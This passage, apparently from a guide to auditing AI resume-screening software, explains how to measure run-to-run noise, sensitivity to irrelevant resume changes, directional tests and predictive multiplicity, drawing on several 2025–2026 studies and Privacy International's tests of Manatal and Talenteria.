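| Cause | Immediate repeats | Next-day and one-month repeats | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Scores vary | Scores vary by about the same amount | Lower the temperature, if the vendor allows it |
| Server load | Scores vary, more at busy times | Depends on how busy the server is | Repeat at quiet and busy hours |
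| Version update | Little effect, unless the update arrives mid-session | Many scores move on the same date | Compare the date with the version log |
| Memory | Scores drift with each submission, or match exactly | Scores may still match exactly | Use a new account and a different order |

Skipping the immediate repeats can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Zhu and Zhang first sent 100 requests to a hosted model, each asking it to rank ten items, and sent them again at least 24 hours later. Only 78 rankings were the same, and they initially called the changes "overnight drift". They then repeated the requests five times a day on two days. Pairs of runs on the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of rankings, and pairs on different days on 80.0%, so the overnight wait had added almost no variation. A second round over five days gave similar results, although one day was noisier than the others.

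For each result, the auditor should log the time, the version or model name, the employer's settings, the order of submission and the complete output. A log can explain a sudden jump, but an unchanged version number does not prove the system is stable. In the overnight test, every recorded field stayed the same while 22 rankings changed. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration that handled the request. One provider's fingerprint took 19 values in a day, and results from requests with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than other results. Another provider's fingerprint never changed, yet its rankings matched only 88% of the time.

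If the vendor will not disclose version numbers, the auditor can resubmit the same few resumes at the start and end of every session. If their scores jump, the product may have changed during the audit. The auditor should also alternate controls and treatments within each session, because an update between a batch of controls and a batch of treatments would look like an effect of the treatment.

### Privacy International's test of Manatal and Talenteria

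Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes such repeats on two commercial products, Manatal and Talenteria. In January and February 2026, the group submitted its two test CVs, one for a legal officer and one for a technologist. One test sent each CV once to each of ten identical vacancies. This resembles real life, since people usually apply for a job once, but the software might have treated the vacancies differently. Talenteria's scores also varied when each CV was sent ten times to a single vacancy, so differences between vacancies cannot fully explain the variation.

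| Platform | Identical submissions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria | Legal officer's own CV | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Technologist's own CV | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Technologist's CV written by ChatGPT | 4.57, except for one 4.4 |
| Manatal | Technologist's own CV | 28% in eight of ten submissions |
| Manatal | Technologist's CV written by ChatGPT | Both 55% and 78% |
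| Talenteria | Legal officer's scripted video interview | 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10 |

The noise depended on the CV as well as the platform. Talenteria's scores for the technologist's ChatGPT-written CV were almost steady, while Manatal's scores for the same sort of CV were 23 percentage points apart. An auditor who tested only one CV could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about either product.

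The interview result is weaker evidence about scoring. The testers gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions across the two roles, but the interviewing software generated different follow-up questions, and the testers replied to these that they would have to get back to it. The software also stalled in some sessions and repeated a question in others. The scores therefore reflect variation in the interview as well as in the scoring. An applicant experiences both, but an auditor who wants to isolate the scoring would need to submit one recording several times.

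The testers then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten legal officer applications fell below that line, although all ten used the same CV. The software also applied the rule inconsistently. It left those two applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but only two went to the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, as had others that the software did not reject. The testers could not tell whether a score of exactly 6 counted as a rejection, but this would not affect applications that scored 2.83. An audit that recorded only scores would have missed this fault, so the auditor should also check the final decision for each repeat.

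The small sample and free-trial accounts weaken the test. An update during the test could also have caused some of the variation, since Manatal described its AI features as a beta version and the technical annex gives neither the time of each submission nor the version that scored it. Manatal did not respond to the findings.

Talenteria acknowledged that its scoring "may involve some variability" and said it had since replaced models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation with the GPT-5 family, and that the software now draws its scoring criteria from each job description. The results therefore describe the product as it was in early 2026, and only a new test could show whether its scoring has become more consistent. The new design may have removed some noise, but the software might also extract different criteria from the same job description each time. Some customers can also choose their own OpenAI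 model, so two employers using Talenteria may have different noise floors.

Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. If a vacancy stays open for six weeks, early and late applicants may get scores from different versions. Privacy International points out that telling applicants about an update afterwards does not make up for this. An employer could instead rescore everyone with the same version before shortlisting.

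### An applicant near the cut-off

Privacy International's results suggest a realistic figure for a worked example. Ten draws from a bell curve span about 3.1 SDs on average, so Talenteria's ranges of 1.73 and 1.4 points imply run-to-run SDs of about 0.56 and 0.45. Suppose that an applicant's score has an SD of 0.5 and would average 6.3 over many runs, and that the employer rejects everyone below 6. Writing Φ for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of SDs from its mean, the probability of rejection is

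Φ((6 − 6.3) / 0.5) = Φ(−0.6) ≈ 0.27

Two runs disagree when one rejects her and the other does not:

2 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40

She has a 27% chance of rejection, and a 40% chance that a second run would give a different decision from the first. If the software averages five independent runs, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. Her chance of rejection drops to 9%, and two such averages lead to different decisions 16% of the time.

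| Average score over many runs | Rejected on one run | Two runs disagree | Rejected on an average of five | Two averages disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.05 | 46% | 50% | 41% | 48% |
| 6.3 | 27% | 40% | 9% | 16% |
| 7.0 | 2% | 4% | Almost never | Almost never |

The same noise hardly affects the decision for someone who averages 7, but for someone who averages 6.05 the decision is close to 50/50, and averaging five runs barely helps.

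### How repeatability varies by task and model

Other software varies much less between runs. Schaus and Ronval had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 handwritten geometry exams four times. The model answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each exam, such as whether the student had reached a particular result, and ordinary code added up the points. The intraclass correlation was 0.99, and two runs differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40. The model was least consistent on an open-ended proof, where it had to judge whether the student's argument was sufficient. Schaus developed the grading application used in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

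Even so, 23 students (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average score was 19.88, just below the passing score of 20. The correlation was high partly because the students' scores varied widely, with an SD of about 8.5 points. Based on the differences between runs that Schaus and Ronval report, the noise in a single score has an SD of about 0.8. In a group whose true scores had an SD of only 2, the same noise would give a reliability of about 0.86, below the usual minimum for decisions about individuals.

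Models also differ in how consistently they perform the same task. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of early 2026 by having each grade 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions three times at a temperature of 0. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. With only 15 answers, these figures are a rough guide, and they are weak evidence about newer versions of the same models.

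The noisiest results come from older, smaller models. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one for that question. The median across questions was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but both exceeded 20% on eight questions. The highest figure was 56%, which is possible because the models could also declare a tie. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

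Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, which makes changes more likely. He also varied which response came first, so some of the changes in the main experiment may come from the order rather than random noise. A strict repeat test would keep the order fixed and test the effect of order separately.

Talenteria argued that qualified recruiters may also weigh the same CV differently. The Thai study offers some support, since its three human examiners agreed with one another less (alpha 0.36) than the three models did (alpha 0.77). Most of the human disagreement came from one question, where the grading rules did not say how to treat a correct answer that omitted a key legal provision. Only one examiner considered the omission decisive. But a fair comparison with a repeat test would have the same examiner grade the same answer twice, rather than compare different examiners.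 The examiners could also explain why they disagreed, while nobody can give an applicant a reason for a score that changed because the server was busy.

### How many repeats to run

A few matching results are weak evidence that a system is stable. If each run has a probability *q* of departing from the usual decision, the probability of ten runs without a departure is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.26. An auditor who runs one resume ten times and sees no change can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate of change is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a change, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

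Privacy International's results show how easily a short test can miss inconsistent scoring. Manatal gave the technologist's own CV 28% in eight of ten submissions. An auditor who saw only three of those ten scores, chosen at random, would have had a 47% chance of seeing 28% every time.

If queries are limited, the auditor has to choose between testing more resumes and repeating each one more times. With 300 queries, the auditor could score 150 resumes twice or 30 resumes ten times. The first option usually gives a better estimate of how many applicants would get a different decision on a second run. The second shows how uncertain each applicant's result is, but 30 resumes may include hardly anyone near the cut-off. A sensible compromise is to score everyone twice, then score applicants who are near the cut-off or whose decisions changed at least ten more times. The auditor should not report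 the rate in this second group as the rate for all applicants, because this group was more likely to have unstable results.

A small pilot on separate resumes shows whether the pass mark is achievable. Zhu and Zhang set theirs without first measuring the noise. They required 99% of rankings to match in their overnight test and got 78%, and in an earlier test they required a rank correlation of 0.90 and got 0.40. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% as many queries would have exposed both problems in advance. An employer whose pilot falls short like this should fix the software or stop relying on small differences in score, since relaxing the pass mark would not reduce the harm to applicants.

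### Whether averaging cures the problem

Averaging improves the product if the vendor builds it in. When the software scores every applicant five times and uses the average, the auditor should test that average by comparing one set of five runs with another. But if the auditor averages five runs and the employer uses only one, the audit tests a different system from the one applicants face. In the worked example, the report would put the applicant's risk of rejection at 9% when it is 27%.

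Zhu and Zhang recommend deciding in advance how many times to run the software and how to combine the results, then keeping every result. Rerunning the software until two results agree, or discarding a result that disagrees with the others, would make almost any system look stable. In a simulation based on their same-day results, combining five rankings at a time raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%.

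Averaging works less well when the underlying difference is small. In the worked example, bringing the risk of rejection below 1% takes about 16 runs for the applicant who averages 6.3 and about 540 for the one who averages 6.05. In the earlier test, a model estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a maths problem was correct, and in 12 of 32 groups at least two estimates were exactly equal. A simulation never reached the required correlation, even with 500 samples per estimate, or 748,000 queries in all. If two applicants are about equally qualified, more runs may settle their average scores to another decimal place, but the difference would still be a poor reason to interview only one of them.

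Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that the software makes every time. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had three models pick genes from a table of statistical results and compared their choices with those of a standard statistical procedure. In one task, the models had to choose the top 20 from a set of borderline genes, and each returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini 3's list matched the standard procedure's list exactly. Of all the genes on GPT-5.2's list or the procedure's, only 14% were on both. Claude Opus 4.5's list had no genes in common with the procedure's. In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

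A vendor can also make repeats match without reducing the noise by saving each applicant's first score or fixing the random seed. The applicant who averages 6.3 still has a 27% chance of scoring below 6, but resubmitting the same file will no longer reveal the problem. Matching repeats do have some value, because a recruiter who opens her record twice sees the same number and can check how the software arrived at it. The auditor can check whether the noise is still there by adding a blank space to the end of the resume and submitting it as a new applicant's.

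## Testing changes that should not matter

After measuring the noise floor, the auditor submits each resume as a control and again as a treatment, with one facet changed that should make no difference. Building the treatments is most of the work, because nearly every edit to a document changes several things at once.

### Building the treatments

Each treatment tests an assumption that the employer makes by ranking all its applicants in one list.

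| Facet | Treatment | Assumption it tests | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | The same text as a PDF | People who upload different formats are comparable | The parser may drop or reorder text |
| Layout | Two columns instead of one | The software reads every template equally well | The order of the extracted sentences |
| Wording | The same facts, rephrased | Scores depend on qualifications, not phrasing | Matches with words in the job advertisement |
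| Length | A summary that repeats facts already given | Saying something twice adds no merit | Emphasis |
| Source document | A LinkedIn profile instead of a resume | The two sources are interchangeable | The facts themselves |
| Date of scoring | The same file, a month later | Early and late applicants are comparable | The software version |

The auditor cannot remove every side effect in the last column. Replacing "managed" with "led" keeps the meaning, but if the job advertisement asks for someone who has "managed" people, the resume loses a keyword. Using several rewordings prevents the result from depending on one word. Rhea and colleagues prepared six versions of each resume to vary one facet at a time.

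The effect of the source document is the hardest to isolate, because people write different things on LinkedIn than on a resume. An auditor can isolate it by pasting the resume's text into a test profile, or can use both documents as the person wrote them to see what applicants experience. The auditor should report which method they used.

Controls and treatments must also cover the same people. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When they reworded the instructions for a subset, the gap between Black and white names seemed to shift by 0.32. But the applications under Black names in that subset were already rated lower before the rewording (2.96 on average, against 3.39). Comparing names on the same applications reduced the shift to 0.01. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) avoids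 this problem by using the same 150 tasks for its five reruns and four reworded prompts.

### Checking that the content survived

A validation gate is a check that every treatment must pass before the auditor submits it. The gate in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, by Chen and Xiao, requires each treatment to keep the required facts, add no new job-relevant skills, reveal nothing about how strong the candidate is meant to be, and be written without any help from the software under test.

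Software can apply such rules to thousands of resumes, but it will miss changes of emphasis. A rewrite that turns "led a team of five" into "worked in a team of five" keeps the number and the word "team" but loses the seniority. People catch more of these changes. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues read 80 of their generated pairs and removed four with minor errors. If a stability audit allows at most 2% of decisions to change, a 5% error rate in the treatments could be enough to fail the system.

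With a limit that strict, someone should read every treatment. One way to do this is to give each reviewer a single version of a resume, ask for a list of the person's qualifications, and compare the lists. It also helps to reread the resumes whose decisions flipped, mixed with some whose decisions did not, so that the reviewers don't know which result they are explaining.

### What to compare the result with

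The auditor submits controls and treatments in random order, as in the earlier file-format example. If the software compares applicants side by side, their position in the list is another facet. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first of four applicants gained 0.11 places on average, while the models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured applicants listed later. The direction evidently depends on the system or the prompt, so rotating the order is safer than correcting for a known bias.

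A control and its treatment should not appear in the same list. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models tied every set of applications that differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. An auditor would learn from such a test that the software recognises duplicates, but would learn little about how it treats people who apply separately.

To account for the noise floor, the auditor submits each control twice and each treatment once. If 3% of decisions differ between the two control runs and 8% differ between the first control run and the treatment, the treatment accounts for about five percentage points. The auditor calculates a confidence interval for this estimate by resampling people, keeping each person's results together.

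Even a difference well above the noise floor may not be due to the facet the auditor meant to test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. In a second experiment on medical triage, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not significantly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with, because the amount of altered text can itself affect the answers. On one triage question, flips rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) likewise warns that ordinary significance tests often flag irrelevant rewordings, and compares each new wording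 with a set of irrelevant ones.

The paraphrase helps an auditor explain why a decision changed. If swapping a name and paraphrasing a sentence each change 14% of decisions, the auditor cannot say that the software is especially sensitive to names. But the system still fails the wording test, and applicants still get different results for no good reason. Yang and colleagues used only 100 cases in the triage experiment, so their null results may partly reflect a small sample.

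A random-scoring baseline shows how bad a flip rate is. If software ignores the resume and passes a share *p* of applicants at random, two runs disagree on

2*p*(1 − *p*)

of them. For an employer that passes one applicant in ten, that is 18%, so a flip rate of 9% would be half of what pure chance produces.

Finally, the auditor should check that the test can find a fault. One way is to subtract five points from every PDF's score in a copy of the results and see whether the analysis detects the change. Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to their rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero, so their study could have missed a bias of that size.

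### Changes that should move the score

A program that gives everyone 70 out of 100 would pass every test described so far, so the auditor also needs to test changes that should move the score in a known direction.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts a software engineering technique called metamorphic testing to language software and describes both kinds of test. The output should stay the same in an invariance test and move a certain way, or at least not the opposite way, in a directional test. When the researchers tested Google's sentiment analysis tool on tweets, swapping one place name for another changed 20.8% of the results, and adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made 34.6% of the tweets score as more positive. Neither test requires knowing the correct score for the original tweet, so the approach is useful in hiring, where nobody knows an applicant's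 correct score.

For a resume *x*, a weaker version *x*⁻ that lacks a required qualification and a stronger version *x*⁺ with an extra relevant one, the rule used by Roy and colleagues is

*f*(*x*⁻) ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*⁺)

Removing evidence must not raise the score, and adding evidence must not lower it. A program that gives everyone a score of 70 satisfies this rule because the rule allows equal scores, so the auditor must also set a minimum share of cases in which the score changes.

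Audits need to test added and removed qualifications separately, because a tool that overlooks missing requirements would do well if only additions were tested. Roy and colleagues built 15 versions of a resume for each of 14 jobs and had four models check off the qualifications one by one. All four reliably noticed added qualifications, but when three required ones were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

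### A test of both properties

Chen and Xiao ran both kinds of test on the same candidates in a study published in September 2026. They chose 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they require, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote each of the 102 profiles in five forms. The original used bullet points. The second added redundant text, the third turned the bullets into paragraphs, the fourth polished the prose as an AI writing tool would, and the fifth imitated the jumbled text that a parser can produce.

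Of the 510 resumes, 505 passed the validation gate. The published counts are consistent with a single profile failing in all five forms, including the original. If so, the gate never rejected a rewrite of an original it had accepted, either because the rewriting was careful or because the rules were too coarse to catch subtler changes.

The models scored every resume separately. For each pair of candidates for the same job, Chen and Xiao noted who scored higher with the original resumes, then checked whether the higher scorer changed when both resumes took another form. This gave 1,000 comparisons. The study has no random baseline, so the last row of the table is a calculation.

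| System | Stronger candidate scores higher | Decisions flipped | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% | 0.63 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 31.1% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% | 0.76 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% | 0.99 |
| TF-IDF (keyword matching) | 47.6% | 5.2% | 0.98 |
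| Random scores without ties | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model that ordered candidates best still flipped almost three in ten decisions, and Gemma 2 was close to random on both measures. The keyword programs were very stable, partly because the rewrites kept most of their keywords, but they were nearly useless for ordering candidates. Their ordering may be slightly better than the results suggest, because a tie counts as a failure to prefer the stronger candidate.

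For Qwen2.5, Chen and Xiao also broke the flips down by type of rewrite. Jumbled layout flipped 47.2% of decisions, AI polish 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and redundant text 25.2%. An employer could reduce the flips caused by jumbled layout by fixing its parser, without changing the model.

The prompt format also mattered. Putting the request in the chat format that Llama 3.1 was trained on raised its correct orderings from 62.2% to 78.1% and cut its flips from 35.7% to 29.6%. The same change doubled Gemma 2's correct orderings, from 28.7% to 57.6%, but raised its flips from 36.3% to 45.6%. An auditor who tests a model without the vendor's prompt may therefore get quite different results from those applicants face.

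The flip rates probably overstate the problem for unequal candidates. About 200 of the 1,000 comparisons were between equally competent candidates, and a tie that became a one-point lead counted as a flip. Even if all 200 flipped for Llama 3.1, 96 of the other 800 (12%) must have flipped too. The study also reports no repeat runs on unchanged resumes, so some flips may be run-to-run variation. The candidates are invented, and all six models are small, open and much weaker than those vendors could use by late 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about any product on sale, but the same study design would work on a commercial product.

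### Testing validity when nobody knows who is best

Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and past hiring decisions may have been wrong. Castleman and colleagues, writing in February 2026, avoid both problems by comparing only resumes whose correct order follows from how they were built:

1. Take a real job advertisement and list its required and preferred qualifications.
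2. Generate a base resume that has exactly the required ones.
3. Remove one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or add as many preferred ones to make a stronger candidate.
4. For equal pairs, reword the base resume and add details that should not matter, such as a name associated with a different race or sex.

Castleman and colleagues built 6,809 pairs of resumes, mostly from job advertisements on the recruitment platform Greenhouse, and tested nine models on them. For each pair, the model may choose one resume or abstain. It should choose the stronger candidate if there is one and abstain if the two are equal.

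When the candidates differed by one qualification, the models chose correctly in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which AI had written the resumes. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since then may well exceed these figures. The one-qualification results still matter most, because applicants for competitive jobs are often that close.

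Results from two of the weaker models show why an auditor needs both equal and unequal pairs. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger candidate about equally often, in 74% and 72% of unequal pairs. But the smaller model abstained on only 18% of equal pairs, while the larger one abstained on 96%. The larger model also abstained on 26% of unequal pairs, and when it did choose, it was right about 97% of the time. Castleman and colleagues use a random baseline of 50%, which suits a system that always chooses. A system that often abstains can score below 50% while making few wrong choices.

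The method depends on the labels being right. The paper presents one pair as a common error because seven of eight models abstained when one resume listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education. But the advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so if both candidates had the experience, the models were arguably right to abstain. Results were also about nine percentage points lower when the researchers started from real resumes posted on Reddit, so tests with invented resumes probably overstate how well the models perform.

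The method also cannot rank every pair of candidates. It can rank someone who knows Python and SQL above someone who knows only Python, but it cannot rank a Python expert against an SQL expert, and much of a recruiter's work consists of comparisons like that.

### Is good writing irrelevant?

Writing quality is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than file format. Iowa State University's *What Employers Want* reproduces a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which 77.1% of employers said they look for written communication skills on a resume. An employer could therefore reasonably object to an audit that treats polished and clumsy versions of a resume as equal.

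There is evidence that writing did carry information. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, workers who tailored their proposals to the job were more likely to complete it successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored also improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers hired. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks on the same platform fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived, and that employers turned to work histories instead.

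By contrast, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, found that help with writing benefited jobseekers. In their experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, those who had help from non-generative writing software were hired 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. The researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied. Their explanation is that clear writing makes ability easier to see.

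These findings are compatible, because tailoring a proposal used to take effort, while correcting errors makes a resume easier to read. They suggest that auditors should split "writing quality" into separate facets. Tailoring and AI polish are now poor evidence of what a person can do, so it is hard to defend a score that depends strongly on them. Clarity is harder to judge, because a lower score may be fair if a sentence is so garbled that a careful recruiter could not tell what the applicant did.

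One way to decide which changes should not matter is to ask experts. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the patient's gender or tone in medical cases and kept the cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after. On these cases, the accuracy of five models fell by 1.3 to 14.2 percentage points, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. The comparison favours the physicians because the researchers selected cases on which most physicians were consistent, but the drop in accuracy is still evidence against the models. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that two descriptions can receive the same yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent.

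Expert judgments can also change with presentation, so they are not a fixed standard. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians' recommendations shifted markedly when they read an AI-written summary of a case instead of the original description. Recruiters may be just as sensitive, so their agreement with the software could mean that both are reacting to the same polished presentation.

In hiring, the employer decides what the job requires, but it should have to do so before seeing any results. The auditor can ask the employer to put on record whether the job requires good writing, and why, and can show the answer to applicants' representatives. The answer should be different for a copywriting job than for a warehouse job. If the parties still disagree, the auditor can report the effect of writing quality separately and leave it out of the overall pass or fail.

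The auditor can also compare how much polished prose and qualifications affect the score. In the earlier example from Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications lowered a model's average score by 12.5 points, or about four points each. Suppose that polishing the prose raised the score by five points on the same system. An applicant who lacked one required qualification but used a writing tool would then outscore one who had it and wrote plainly, which even an employer that cares about writing might not want.

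## Testing retrained models, new populations and manipulated inputs

Repeat tests and input-change tests use the model the vendor has already trained. Retraining tests show how much an applicant's result depends on which model the vendor happened to train. To run them, the auditor needs the training data and code, or a vendor willing to do the retraining. To check whether the software works for a group of people unlike those in the training data, the auditor usually also needs records of what later happened to people in the new group.

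### Equally accurate models that disagree

Equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people, as in the proof by Long and colleagues. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. In their example, four scoring formulas each classify 75 of 100 cases correctly, and no formula of the same type does better. Any two of the four classify 50 cases differently, and for every case, at least one formula predicts yes and another predicts no.

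To measure the problem, Marx and colleagues compare the model a vendor would normally deploy with every competing model whose error rate is higher by at most a small margin, such as one percentage point.

ambiguity = people whose decision at least one competing model would change / all people

discrepancy = the most decisions that any single competing model would change / all people

In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity matters to an applicant who asks whether another equally good model would have accepted her, and discrepancy matters to an employer about to replace one model with another.

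Accuracy limits discrepancy because two models can disagree on a yes-or-no decision only if one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The four formulas, with error rates of 25% each, reach this limit of 50%.

Using COMPAS data about rearrests and a tolerance of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets from US criminal justice. It can also differ by race. In the data on violent rearrests, 72.9% of African-Americans could get a conflicting prediction, compared with 37.2% of white people.

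Both measures count every conflict, however slight. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) points out that the measures can be high simply because models give most people nearly tied scores. Someone who scores 0.51 with one model and 0.49 with another counts as much as someone who scores 0.9 and 0.1. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore adapts the measures to risk scores and counts only changes above a size the user chooses.

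### How evenly the models split

Ambiguity treats a person the same way whether one model in a hundred disagrees or fifty do. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* instead defines self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If *B*₀ models vote no, *B*₁ vote yes and *B* is the total,

SC = 1 − 2 × *B*₀ × *B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Suppose that 101 models split 60 to 41. Then

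SC = 1 − (2 × 60 × 41) / (101 × 100) ≈ 0.51

Two models picked at random agree about this person 51% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match. If all 101 models agreed, self-consistency would be 1.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) prefer a simpler number, the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority. Here it is 41/101, or 0.41.

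The auditor can calculate either number with the bootstrap, this time resampling the training records:

1. Set aside a test group of people whose records no model will learn from.
2. Draw a new training set from the remaining records at random, putting each record back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train a model on this set with the vendor's usual procedure.
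4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are about 100 models.
5. Run everyone in the test group through every model, count the votes and calculate each person's self-consistency.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with other random test groups to see how much the results vary.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* reports results from this procedure for 101 random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees. On the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, so for each of them at least about 18% of the models gave the minority prediction. For nearly a quarter of people, self-consistency was close to 0.5. On Old Adult, a dataset for predicting income, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

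Resampling the data matters when retraining models to test their stability. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half the cases were impossible to predict. When they trained 10,000 models on the same records, the models behaved alike even on those cases, so the test badly understated the problem. With resampled records, 200 models were enough for a good approximation. This may help explain why a quick check by Marx and colleagues, using 1,100 models that differed only in their settings, found an ambiguity of 10% on the COMPAS data, where their full search had found 44%. An auditor can therefore use a quick check to find disagreement between models, but should not use it to certify that there is none.

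Actual disagreement can also be much lower than the theoretical maximum. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 similarly accurate models that could replace it and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, although 78 models that were each wrong about 35% of people could in theory agree as little as 54% of the time. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of cases.

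The disagreements in Catalonia mostly concerned people near the cut-off, although the models gave quite different weights to the same facts. Singh and Castillo accepted only models in which error rates differed little between groups and progress in rehabilitation could not raise the risk score, and they suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement. However, all 78 models were trained on the same records, so a test with resampled records might have found more disagreement.

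### Whether disagreement wrongs anyone

Vendors cannot entirely avoid predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models reach different decisions about the same person. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that if a model makes errors, an equally accurate model could make its errors about different people, so they do not treat the disagreement as a failure by the vendor. They object to relying on a decision despite that disagreement. If half of the equally accurate models would accept an applicant, the software's overall accuracy gives her no reason to trust its rejection.

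Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act supports this view, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough. The law is also unsettled outside the EU. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines hiring under Canadian anti-discrimination law, found little earlier discussion of whether this kind of arbitrariness is unlawful.

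Some disagreement between employers' models may help applicants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) weighs arbitrariness against outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same result everywhere. If every employer used the same model, an applicant it misjudged would be rejected everywhere, whereas a different model might give her a chance. This benefit is small in law or medicine, where people usually have no equivalent alternative. It also does little to justify conflicting predictions that fall mainly on one racial group.

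The effect of the disagreement on people depends on how decision-makers use the scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years, and the two were about equally accurate. Admissions officers saw each applicant's score from one model, chosen at random. The models gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

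For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about. The university also used no cut-off scores. If an employer's software rejects everyone below a cut-off, using a different model can directly change whether an applicant is rejected.

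### Abstaining and averaging

One remedy is to make no automated decision when the models disagree. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* tests a method that takes the majority vote of 101 models but abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75, which happens when fewer than 87 of them agree. On Old Adult, the method misclassified 8% of the people it decided on, compared with 17% for a typical single model. The error rate among the people it abstained on was close to 40%, so many of the abstentions avoided a mistake.

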